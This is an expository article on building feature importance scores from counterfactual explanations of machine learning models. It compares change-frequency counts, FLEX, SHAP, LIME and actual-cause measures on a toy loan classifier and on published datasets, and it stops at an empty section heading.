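# Estimating Feature Importance from Counterfactual Explanations

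## What counterfactual explanations and feature importance scores are

A counterfactual explanation is a version of a machine learning model's input, changed so that the model gives a different prediction. A feature importance score is a number that measures how much one of the model's input variables, or features, matters to what the model computes. For some years researchers mostly studied the two separately, but since 2019 several groups have been building importance scores from sets of counterfactuals. Whether to trust these scores depends partly on what "important" means, and the older scoring methods already define it in different ways.

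Take a bank that uses a model to screen loan applications. The features are things like income, existing debt and years at the current address. From these the model computes a number, say an estimated default probability of 0.62. The bank has also fixed a threshold, say 0.5, and refuses anybody whose number exceeds it. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, call the number $f(x)$ the model's output and the resulting class $F(x)$ its prediction:

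$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's list of feature values, $t$ is the threshold, and 1 means refusal. If the applicant pays off a credit card and the output falls from 0.62 to 0.55, the output has changed but the prediction has not. Only some importance scores are affected by such a change. The query instance is the input whose prediction is being explained, in this case the refused application.

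### Counterfactuals and the algorithms that find them

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions under European data protection law. In their example, a lender rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. People can use such an explanation without understanding the inside of the model, which would be hard even for the small neural network in their demonstration, with its 941 weights.

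Not every input with a different prediction is useful, though. An applicant with ten million pounds and no debts would also have got the loan, but knowing that doesn't help someone earning £30,000. The usual definition therefore requires a different prediction, closeness to the query instance, and plausibility, meaning that such an applicant could exist. Many researchers also want sparsity (few changed features). The definition has been stable, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) still requires a minimal change and describes sparsity as often desired. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) derive five types of counterfactual explanation from a set of axioms. Some types explain a whole class rather than one decision, but Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods produce just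 one of the five, which explains a single decision.

An algorithm that searches for counterfactuals is a generator. The one that Wachter and colleagues proposed holds the trained model fixed and looks for the changed input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term measures how far the output at $x'$ lies from a target $y'$, and $d(x,x')$ measures how far $x'$ has moved from the query instance. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of missing the target. In practice one solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and solves again until the output comes close enough to $y'$. Because the search can get stuck in a local minimum, Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. (They add that the other results can serve as a varied set of alternatives.)

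For the distance they suggest adding up the changes in all the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The MAD is the median distance of a feature's values from their median. If incomes in the data have a MAD of £10,000, a raise of £15,000 counts as a change of 1.5. Dividing by the MAD puts pounds and years on a common scale. Summing absolute changes, rather than squared ones, tends to leave most features unchanged.

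A comparison by Wachter and colleagues suggests that the choice of distance matters. They trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would bring each of five students to an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two recorded values, the search changed GPA by absurd amounts. One student's went from 3.7 to −1.6, another's from 2.7 to 8.4. GPA spans a few points and the exam score spans dozens, so a distance that ignores scale penalizes even a large change in GPA only lightly. With the MAD-weighted distance, GPA did not change for any of the five students. The exam score changed instead, along with race for the two Black students. The model was the same in both searches, so changing the distance was enough to change which features a reader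 would have taken as decisive.

A single counterfactual may also be the wrong one for the person who receives it. An applicant who learns that cheaper rent would have secured the loan might have found it easier to clear a debt. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore built DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a generator that returns $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ together. It minimises

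$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i), y\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K)$$

where $y$ is the desired class. The first two terms do the same jobs as before, with one repair. Squared error keeps pulling the output towards 0 or 1 long after the prediction has flipped, which means larger changes than the applicant needs. DiCE uses a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the output is past the threshold by a fixed margin. The distance again divides each continuous change by its MAD. For a categorical feature it charges 1 for any change and 0 for none, so a new university degree costs as much as a new category of anything else.

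The added last term contains the determinant of $K$, a table of similarities between the counterfactuals with entries $K_{ij} = 1/(1 + \mathrm{dist}(c_i, c_j))$. The determinant grows as the counterfactuals move apart. For two counterfactuals at distance $\delta$, it is $1 - 1/(1+\delta)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and close to 1 when they are far apart. Since the loss subtracts the determinant, spreading the counterfactuals out lowers the loss, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control how much closeness to the original input is traded for this spread. The loss does not include sparsity, because counting changed features makes the optimisation awkward. Mothilal and colleagues instead adjust the counterfactuals for sparsity after the search. Users can also forbid changes to particular features or limit their range.

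DiCE is still a standard baseline, and *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) lists it among the widely adopted methods. A cruder method skips the optimisation and takes the nearest existing data points with the other prediction. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) used 100 such neighbours per query instance, partly because their models were tree-based and so had no gradients to guide a search.

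### Local and global importance

An importance score can be local, describing one prediction, or global, describing how a model behaves across a dataset. Scores that come from the counterfactuals of one query instance are local. Local and global importance can differ. For example, existing debt may cause most of a bank's refusals but play no part in the refusal of an applicant who owes nothing. Global scores can also be built from local ones. In *xplainfi*, a paper on software for global importance, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) mention the common practice of averaging the absolute values of each feature's local scores.

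The best-known local scores rest on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. For a model, the players are the features. Add the features one at a time in some order, and record how much the result changes when feature $i$ joins. Then average that change over every possible order. Written as a sum over the sets $S$ of features that might already be present when $i$ joins, with $N$ the set of all $m$ features, this is

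$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With three features, it is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when $S$ contains only one of the other two features, and 1/3 when $S$ contains both. The function $v(S)$ is the result with only the features in $S$ present.

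But what is a loan model's result when income is absent? Most models cannot run with a gap in the input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, answered with SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which fills the gap with other people's values. In its usual form,

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim B}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{N \setminus S})\bigr]$$

where $B$ is the background dataset, typically the training data or a sample from it. Keep the applicant's own values for the features in $S$, copy the remaining values from a background applicant, run the model, and average the outputs over the whole background. (Strictly, Lundberg and Lee start from an expectation conditional on the known features, and reach this version by assuming that the features are independent.) The scores then add up to the applicant's output minus the average background output. Lundberg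 and Lee also proved a uniqueness result. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values reproduce the output exactly, give nothing to missing features, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination.

This uniqueness holds only for a fixed $v$, and $v$ includes the background dataset. In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of a feature with weight $w_i$ is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the background average. An income of £30,000 therefore gets a large score if the background average is £50,000 and a very small one if it is £31,000. Albini, Long and colleagues list the usual choices of background dataset as the full training set, the training examples with a different label, and those with a different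 prediction.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), computes local scores differently. It generates many altered copies of the query instance, for example by deleting random words from a text, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model with a limited number of features, weighting each copy by its closeness to the original, and uses the coefficients as the scores. In one test, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was 94 percent accurate on unseen posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, nearly all of them from the atheism group. The linear model only has to match the classifier near the query instance, but Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful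 linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is sharply nonlinear even there.

Permutation importance is global, and it measures accuracy instead of output. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests. One shuffles a single feature's values across the dataset, which cuts that feature's link to everything else, and checks how much worse the unchanged model predicts. In the notation of Burk and colleagues, with loss function $L$, true outcome $Y$ and shuffled feature $\tilde{X}_j$,

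$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j}))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f(X))\bigr]$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for the other features, left as they were. Since shuffling is random, Burk and colleagues advise repeating it and averaging. The method needs the true outcomes, which SHAP and LIME do not, so a bank can only compute it for past applicants whose repayment record it knows. And the answer belongs to one model: Fisher (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, points out that a variable on which one accurate model depends may be unimportant to another.

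### Why derive scores from counterfactuals

One reason to add counterfactuals as a fourth source of scores is that the three established methods were not designed to find what would change a decision. Changing the feature that contributes most to a refusal may not be enough to reverse it, and the applicant may not be able to change that feature. Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* that changing the top-scoring features need not produce a different outcome, and that the features a counterfactual changes need not include the top-scoring ones. Scores drawn from counterfactuals are at least based on changes that alter the prediction.

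A counterfactual on its own does not rank the features it changes. If it changes income, debt and address, it does not show which change mattered most. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played no part in the decision, since each counterfactual reveals only some of what the decision depends on. A larger set reveals more. When Mothilal and colleagues trained a simple nearest-neighbour classifier only on DiCE's counterfactuals, it imitated the original model near the query instance about as accurately as LIME did. But few applicants want to read a hundred counterfactuals, and a handful of feature scores can summarize them. The simplest score is a count of how often each feature changes.

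Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to want a ranking of features by importance. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rules on credit refusals, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. The agency thinks that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, but the notice does not have to explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The rule therefore calls for the top of an importance ranking and does not require the changed values that a counterfactual provides. Albini and colleagues report that some critics argue that counterfactuals fail to identify principal reasons in this sense and that importance scores succeed. Turning counterfactuals into importance scores is one way to answer these critics.

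The CFPB does not prescribe a method, but it gives two acceptable ones for scoring systems. One finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Choosing between them is much like choosing the background dataset in SHAP, and the first already compares a refused applicant with people who only just passed. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) specifically addressed refusals by complex algorithms. The agency withdrew it on 12 May 2025, but the duty to give principal reasons comes from the regulation itself.

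### A running example

A toy classifier, adapted from Albini and colleagues, is small enough to check by hand and already raises most of the difficulties. It has five features, each either 0 or 1, and its prediction is

$$F(x) = 1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad x_1 \text{ AND } \bigl(x_2 \text{ OR } (x_3 \text{ AND } x_4)\bigr)$$

The feature $x_5$ does not affect the prediction. The query instance has all five features equal to 1, so its prediction is 1. The model could represent a bank that refuses a loan if it is unsecured ($x_1$) and the applicant has either a low income ($x_2$) or both a short credit history ($x_3$) and high debt ($x_4$). The bank also records whether the applicant rents ($x_5$) but does not use this in its decision.

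Of the 32 possible inputs, 22 have prediction 0. Most of them change more than they need to. For example, setting both $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0 reverses the refusal, but setting $x_1$ to 0 is enough. A counterfactual is irreducible if undoing any one or more of its changes brings back the original prediction (Albini and colleagues say "maximally sparse"). Changing $x_1$ alone is therefore an irreducible counterfactual. If $x_1$ is unchanged, the refusal stands as long as $x_2$ is 1 or $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both 1. Reversing it then requires setting $x_2$ to 0 along with either $x_3$ or $x_4$. So there are three irreducible counterfactuals, which change $x_1$ alone, $x_2$ and $x_3$, or $x_2$ and $x_4$.

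| Features changed | Resulting input $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, x_5)$ | In the loan story |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Offer security |
| $x_2, x_3$ | (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) | Higher income and a longer credit history |
| $x_2, x_4$ | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | Higher income and less debt |

The original lists two different sets, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_3, x_4\}$. These are the minimal sets of features that keep the prediction at 1 as long as they stay at 1, whatever values the other features take. The table here lists sets of features to change instead. The two kinds of set are related, since a change reverses the prediction only if it includes at least one feature from each of the original's two sets.

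A generator does not have to return one of the three. The counterfactual that Albini and colleagues use in their illustration sets all of $x_1$ to $x_5$ to 0. It is valid, but it changes $x_5$ along with the other features, even though no value of $x_5$ affects any prediction. A change that plays no part in altering the prediction is spurious. If a bank took its reasons for refusal from that counterfactual, it would tell the applicant about a factor it never scored.

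## Counting how often each feature changes

The easiest score to compute from a set of counterfactuals is the change-frequency score, which is the share of them in which a feature's value changes. If income differs in seven of an applicant's ten counterfactuals, it scores 0.7. The score is a plausible measure of importance because a feature that changes often probably matters to the decision. However, in two models small enough to work through by hand, the most influential feature either ties with a much weaker one or ranks below it.

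### Where the idea came from

This form of the count goes back to *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019), which generates counterfactuals with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts from random inputs whose prediction differs from that of the query instance, keeps those closest to the instance, alters some of their values, swaps values between them, and repeats this for hundreds of generations. Sharma and colleagues mostly used CERTIFAI to measure robustness and fairness. In an experiment described in one paragraph, they generated counterfactuals for all 768 people in the Pima Indian diabetes dataset, whatever the model had predicted for them, and counted how often each of the eight features changed. Body mass index (BMI) and glucose changed most often.

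XGBoost, a software library for tree-based models, also ranked those two features highest, and Sharma and colleagues call the two sets of scores qualitatively similar. This is weak support, since their counterfactuals came from a neural network and XGBoost's scores describe a different model. BMI's high count may also be misleading. When the researchers put no limits on the values, the search lowered one person's BMI from 35.3 to 10.1, a change they call infeasible but that counts as much as any other. *ComplAI* (2022) later applied the same definition to the counterfactuals of a validation dataset.

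Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016) used a method close to the count even earlier, in *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*. Their linear model predicted interest in a luxury retailer from several million binary features, each recording whether a person had visited a certain website. For each user, they looked for a minimal set of visits whose removal would change the prediction. They summed each website's scores over all users and divided by the total. Ebay.com came first because so many people had visited it, although 16 other websites had larger coefficients. The ranking was almost the same as one from Shapley values, with a rank correlation of 0.97 among the top 1,000 features. But the only possible change here is to delete a visit, and the model is linear, so the agreement may not carry over to loan applications and neural networks.

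Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues, whose 2021 paper turned the count into a general method, attribute the idea to CERTIFAI and to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019). The second attribution is generous, because Barocas and colleagues propose no count or other score. They group counterfactuals with the principal reasons of American credit law as "feature-highlighting explanations", which point to a few features that matter to a decision.

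But their warnings do apply to counts. A year in the same job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two could highlight different features for the same person. Barocas and colleagues also point out that counterfactuals favour features that are easy to change, and could conceal that a decision depended largely on race. Counts can conceal this too. Analysts often prevent the generator from changing race, sex or age because nobody can act on advice to change them, and those features then score 0 however heavily the model relies on them.

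### The method step by step

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues start with one query instance $x$ and ask a generator for $n$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_n$. The score of feature $j$ is

$$s_j(x, n) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl[c_{k,j} \neq x_j\bigr]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the $k$-th counterfactual has a new value for feature $j$, and 0 if it has the old one. They repeat this for several set sizes, typically from 1 to 8, and average the results to get the local score. For a global score they average the local scores over many inputs. Their own experiments used sets of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 counterfactuals and 200 test inputs per dataset.

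Averaging over set sizes helps because small and large sets have different drawbacks. With $n = 1$, every feature scores either 0 or 1, so the scores barely rank the features. Larger sets give finer scores, but DiCE also pushes the members of a set apart, so a large set may change features that a single counterfactual would have left alone. After averaging, a feature that DiCE changes at every set size scores higher than one it changes only when it has to find eight different counterfactuals. The generator of Wachter and colleagues has no diversity term, and when Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues ran it repeatedly, it sometimes returned the same counterfactual more than once.

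Unlike SHAP values, these scores do not add up to anything in the model's output. They add up to the average number of features that a counterfactual changes. The documentation of the DiCE software library has an example, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The query instance is a 29-year-old married woman who finished high school, has a blue-collar job in the private sector and works 38 hours a week. The model predicts the lower income. From one set of ten counterfactuals, the library computes these scores:

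| Feature | Score for this woman | Global score over 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Type of employer | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| Education | 0.6 | 0.705 |
| Occupation | 0.5 | 0.285 |
| Gender | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| Marital status | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Race | 0.0 | 0.075 |
| Age | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Hours per week | 0.0 | 0.19 |

Her scores add up to 2.0, so the average counterfactual changed two features. A generator that changed four at a time would produce higher scores overall for the same model, so it is unwise to compare scores from different generators. Generators also differ in which features they change most often, as *CounterFlowNet* (2026) reports for the same income data. The type of employer ties for first place for this woman but ranks fourth globally.

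Ten counterfactuals are too few for precise scores. The library found them by random sampling, and if they were independent draws, a score of 0.6 would have a standard error of about 0.15, so a second run could easily rank her top three features differently. The scores also have no sign, so they don't show how a feature changed. A score of 0.5 for occupation means that half the counterfactuals changed her occupation, but a reader has to check the counterfactuals to see what it changed to.

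### A model with two features

To show how counting differs from SHAP and LIME, Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues use a model that predicts 1 when

$$0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \geq 0.5$$

Both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the query instance is (1, 1), where the output is 0.55, slightly above the threshold. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.12 brings the output to 0.496 and flips the prediction. Lowering $x_2$ by 0.51 brings it to 0.499 and also flips the prediction. Either feature can therefore reverse the prediction alone, although $x_2$ has to move about four times as far.

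| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change frequency, with DiCE | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Change frequency, with the generator of Wachter and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.975 |
| SHAP, training data as background | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| SHAP, median values as background | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |

The SHAP scores are easy to check, given that SHAP here explains the 0-or-1 prediction rather than the output. If both features come from a random background input, the prediction is 1 about 3 percent of the time. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 raises this to 50 percent, because $x_2$ then only has to be at least 0.5. Fixing $x_2$ at 1 raises it only to 11 percent, because $x_1$ still has to be at least 0.89. Fixing both raises it to 100 percent. So $x_1$ adds 0.47 if it is fixed first and 0.89 if it is fixed second, an average of 0.68. For $x_2$ the gains are 0.08 and 0.50, an average of 0.29. These averages are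 close to the reported scores of 0.69 and 0.28.

With the median as the only background input, SHAP sets either feature to 0.5 when it is absent. Keeping $x_1$ at 1 gives an output of 0.5, which just reaches the threshold, so SHAP gives $x_1$ all the credit. If the median of $x_2$ had been 0.49, neither feature alone would have reached the threshold and SHAP would have scored both at 0.5, so counting is not the only method that can rank the features equally.

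Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues attribute the near-tie that counting produces to a real difference in what the methods measure, since counterfactuals are about a feature's power to change the prediction, and $x_2$ does have that power. This is only part of the explanation. The two DiCE scores add up to 1.94, so at least 94 percent of the counterfactuals must have changed both features, even though changing one would have been enough. A counterfactual like (0.92, 0.80), with an output of 0.494, changes both and is irreducible, since undoing either change brings back the original prediction. A search that adjusts all the values a little at a time will often end at such a point, and will seldom leave a feature at exactly its old value.

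Any change to a feature counts fully, however small. A feature too weak to flip the prediction alone could therefore score close to 1 if the generator changed it slightly in every counterfactual. This makes the near-tie poor evidence that the two features are equally important. If the search had returned only the nearest counterfactual, measured by the sum of the absolute changes, $x_1$ would have scored 1 and $x_2$ 0.

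### FLEX: regions and a threshold

Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025), in *FLEX*, extend the count in two ways, and one of them addresses this problem. FLEX stands for "Feature importance from Layered counterfactual EXplanations". Its local score is the same share as before, computed from one set of $n$ counterfactuals. For a group of $N$ inputs $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$, the score is the average

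$$F_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_j\bigl(x^{(i)}, n\bigr)$$

$F_j$ is a global score if the inputs are a random sample of the cases with an undesirable prediction, and a regional score if they are a query instance and its nearest neighbours. The regional score is new, and is motivated by the possibility that a feature may matter a lot for some cases, such as inexperienced drivers, and very little for others. Keshtmand and colleagues also report the standard deviation of the local scores, to show how much a feature's importance varies from case to case.

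Keshtmand and colleagues find neighbours using the Hamming distance, which is the number of features on which two inputs differ. This suits categories such as types of road junction, but works badly for amounts of money, because an income of £30,000 is as far from £30,001 as from £90,000. They report regional results only for a dataset in which every feature is categorical.

The threshold is for continuous features. FLEX counts a change only if

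$$\frac{|c_{k,j} - x_j|}{\mathrm{range}_j} > \tau_j$$

where $\mathrm{range}_j$ is the difference between the feature's largest and smallest values in the training data and $\tau_j$ is a number that the user chooses. DiCE counts every change above a tiny tolerance, such as one millionth. On 4,269 loan applications, Keshtmand and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and found that the applicant's credit score changed often but not always by much. A plain count cannot show this.

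A threshold removes trivial changes, but it can also remove the changes that matter most. In the two-feature model, a change of 0.12 in $x_1$ flips the prediction, while $x_2$ has to move by more than 0.5. With $\tau = 0.2$, a counterfactual that lowers $x_1$ by 0.12 adds nothing to the score of $x_1$, but one that lowers $x_2$ to 0.49 adds to the score of $x_2$. The threshold would therefore raise the weaker feature's score relative to the stronger one's, because the weaker feature has to move further. The threshold cannot separate small changes that are accidents of the search from those that show the model is very sensitive to a feature.

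#### Accident severity in Addis Ababa

The regional analysis uses 12,316 traffic accidents recorded in Addis Ababa between 2017 and 2020. Keshtmand and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether an accident was severe, with 83 percent accuracy. They then used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals per accident, leaving out immutable features such as the driver's age and sex. Across 200 severe accidents, the features that changed most often were driving experience (0.34), the cause of the accident (0.33) and the type of junction (0.29). This global ranking broadly agrees with SHAP's. The standard deviations were large (0.24, 0.23 and 0.24), so the researchers then looked at regions.

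Each of the four regions consisted of a randomly chosen severe accident with a certain property and its four nearest neighbours with the same property. For drivers with less than a year's experience, driving experience changed most often, followed by the weather. For accidents in rain, the weather changed most often. In normal weather it rarely changed, and the cause of the accident was among the features that changed most often. These results make sense, since the generator mostly changed whatever was unfavourable about the case.

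The region of drivers with more than ten years' experience is harder to interpret. In the text, Keshtmand and colleagues first name the type of junction as the largest contributor and later name vehicle movement, but in their table of feature values the type of collision changed most often. All five accidents were collisions between vehicles, and 50 percent of the counterfactuals changed that value. The type of junction changed in 44 percent. Driving experience changed in 42 percent, which means that the model often predicted a milder accident for a less experienced driver. Keshtmand and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers may be overconfident, but they call for domain experts to investigate. Driving experience also has a high score in the region of novices, although the helpful changes there go in the opposite direction.

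Five accidents per region are too few to support firm conclusions. The fifty counterfactuals in a region are not independent, because ten belong to each accident and the accidents were chosen for their similarity. Given the global standard deviation of 0.24, even the average score for driving experience across five accidents picked at random from the whole dataset would typically differ from the global score by about 0.11. The first and fifth features in the global ranking are separated by the same amount.

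The correlations between regional and global scores were 0.35 for the experienced drivers and 0.50 for the inexperienced ones. Keshtmand and colleagues conclude that explanations depend on the region. They may be right, but noise would also lower the correlations, and with only nine features a correlation must reach about 0.67 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5 percent level. Regions of several hundred accidents would allow a much better test.

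### Change counts in the running example

The toy classifier from the previous section has neither of the problems described so far, small movements and small samples. Its features are all 0 or 1, and its three irreducible counterfactuals change $x_1$ alone, $x_2$ and $x_3$ together, or $x_2$ and $x_4$ together. Counting gives $x_2$ a score of 2/3, $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ a score of 1/3 each, and $x_5$ a score of 0. The score of 0 is right because the model does not use $x_5$. But $x_2$ scores higher than $x_1$, even though changing $x_1$ alone flips the prediction and changing $x_2$ alone does not.

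The feature $x_1$ appears only once because changing it alone flips the prediction. Any larger set of changes that includes $x_1$ contains at least one unnecessary change, so it is not irreducible and does not count. Changing $x_2$ flips the prediction only if $x_3$ or $x_4$ also changes, so $x_2$ appears twice. If ten interchangeable features could be paired with $x_2$ instead of two, $x_2$ would appear in ten of eleven counterfactuals. The score of $x_1$ would fall to 1/11, although changing it would still flip the prediction every time.

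Voting theorists have known this effect for decades. The toy classifier behaves like a committee in which $x_1$ has three votes, $x_2$ has two, $x_3$ and $x_4$ have one each, and $x_5$ has none, with three votes needed to flip the prediction. The Public Good index, which Manfred Holler proposed for dividing a public good among voters, counts the minimal winning coalitions that each voter belongs to. In this committee, it ranks the member with two votes above the member with three. *The cost of getting local monotonicity* (Freixas and Kurz, 2014) shows that this reversal cannot happen in committees of this kind if all the minimal winning coalitions have the same size. Here, one coalition has a single member and the others have two. Real sets of counterfactuals usually mix sizes too, so the result does not rule out a reversal there.

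Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick brought the same index to machine learning in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021). For each feature, they count the minimal sets containing it whose change can flip the prediction, then divide by $2^{m-1}$, where $m$ is the number of features. This gives $x_2$ a score of 2/16 and $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ a score of 1/16 each, the same ranking as before. They prove that no other score satisfies four conditions: features with the same role score the same, features in no minimal set score zero, the scores add up to a fixed total, and belonging to additional minimal sets never lowers a feature's score. But the last condition already ties importance to membership in minimal sets, whatever their size, so anyone who doubts that counting is the right approach will object to it.

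Their definition does have the advantage of not needing a generator. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, call such minimal sets contrastive explanations and note that exact algorithms can compute them for a wide range of classifiers. With continuous features, counting sets differs from counting counterfactuals. The two-feature model has infinitely many counterfactuals but only two minimal sets, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$, so each feature appears in half of the sets. The tie between the features then follows from the definition and no longer depends on how a search changes values. Larger models are harder to handle because, as Biradar and colleagues acknowledge, the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

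Dropping the requirement of irreducibility corrects the order in the toy classifier, but it creates a different error:

| Feature | Votes | Share of the 3 irreducible counterfactuals | Share of all 22 counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| $x_4$ | 1 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| $x_5$ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Over all 22 counterfactuals the features rank in the order of their votes. But $x_5$ now scores 0.5, because half of the counterfactuals change it for no reason, and it is barely behind $x_3$ and $x_4$. (Keeping to the three irreducible counterfactuals and splitting each one's credit equally among the features it changes puts $x_1$ level with $x_2$.)

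Whether the reversal is a fault depends on what the score is for. Freixas and Kurz report that some voting theorists call any index with this property pathological, while others value such an index because it can reveal things about a voting rule that other indices don't. In a loan model, a high count for $x_2$ means that low income plays a part in most of the minimal ways to reverse the refusal, but it is a poor guide to the principal reason. A bank that took its reasons from the count would put low income ahead of the lack of security, and the applicant might spend a year trying to earn more when offering security would have been enough.

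## Testing whether a feature is necessary, sufficient or responsible

A more direct test than counting is to change one feature, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the prediction changes. In the toy classifier, only changing $x_1$, the lack of security, changes the prediction, although the count ranked it below low income. Every other feature scores 0, including low income, even though two of the three irreducible counterfactuals change it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to give partial credit to features that matter only in combination with others.

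### Actual causes and but-for causes

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues take their version of the test from actual causality, a theory of what caused a particular event. Most causal research instead estimates a cause's usual effect. Here the event is a prediction, and the candidate causes are the feature values of the query instance. Suppose feature $x_j$ has the value $a$ and the prediction is $y^*$. Then $x_j = a$ is an actual cause if the other features can be held at some values, current or different, for which the prediction is $y^*$ when $x_j = a$ but different when $x_j$ has some other value $a'$. A group of features can also be an actual cause, but only if no smaller part of the group qualifies.

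This is easy to satisfy. In their example, a model with three binary features predicts 1 when

$$0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3 \geq 0.5$$

and the query instance is (1, 1, 1). Changing $x_2$ to 0 leaves the sum at 0.5, so the prediction stays the same. If $x_3$ were 0, however, the same change would flip it, which makes $x_2 = 1$ an actual cause. So are the other two values. A but-for cause has to make the difference with all the other features at their present values, and only $x_1 = 1$ does that here.

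To turn these definitions into scores, Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues use two probabilities:

$$\alpha = \Pr(x_j = a \text{ is a cause of } y^* \mid x_j = a,\; y = y^*)$$

$$\beta = \Pr(y = y^* \mid x_j \leftarrow a)$$

The arrow means that $x_j$ is set to $a$ whatever its value was before. Both probabilities are computed over a chosen set of inputs. Necessity, $\alpha$, is how often the value $a$ is a cause of the prediction $y^*$ among the inputs that have both. Sufficiency, $\beta$, is how often the prediction is $y^*$ when $x_j$ is held at $a$ and the other features vary.

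The three-feature model has eight inputs, and it predicts 1 for three of them. If only but-for causes count, $x_1 = 1$ is a cause in all three, so its $\alpha$ is 1. Two of the three have $x_2 = 1$, and it is a but-for cause in one of those two, so its $\alpha$ is 0.5. $\beta$ is 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. No single feature guarantees the prediction, and Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues expect this to be true of most realistic models.

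When they explain one decision, they keep the other features $x_{-j}$ at their actual values and ask what share of the alternative values $a'$ would flip the prediction:

$$\alpha_{CF} = \Pr\nolimits_{a'}\bigl[F(a', x_{-j}) \neq y^*\bigr]$$

In the two-feature model where counting produced a near-tie, replacing a feature's value with a random one between 0 and 1 flips the prediction 89 percent of the time for $x_1$ and 50 percent of the time for $x_2$. Necessity therefore separates the two features, but the size of the gap depends on the range of alternative values. For continuous features, Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues suggest using a limited region around the original value. With values between 0.7 and 1, the rates would be 63 percent for $x_1$ and 0 percent for $x_2$.

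### Measuring necessity and sufficiency with a generator

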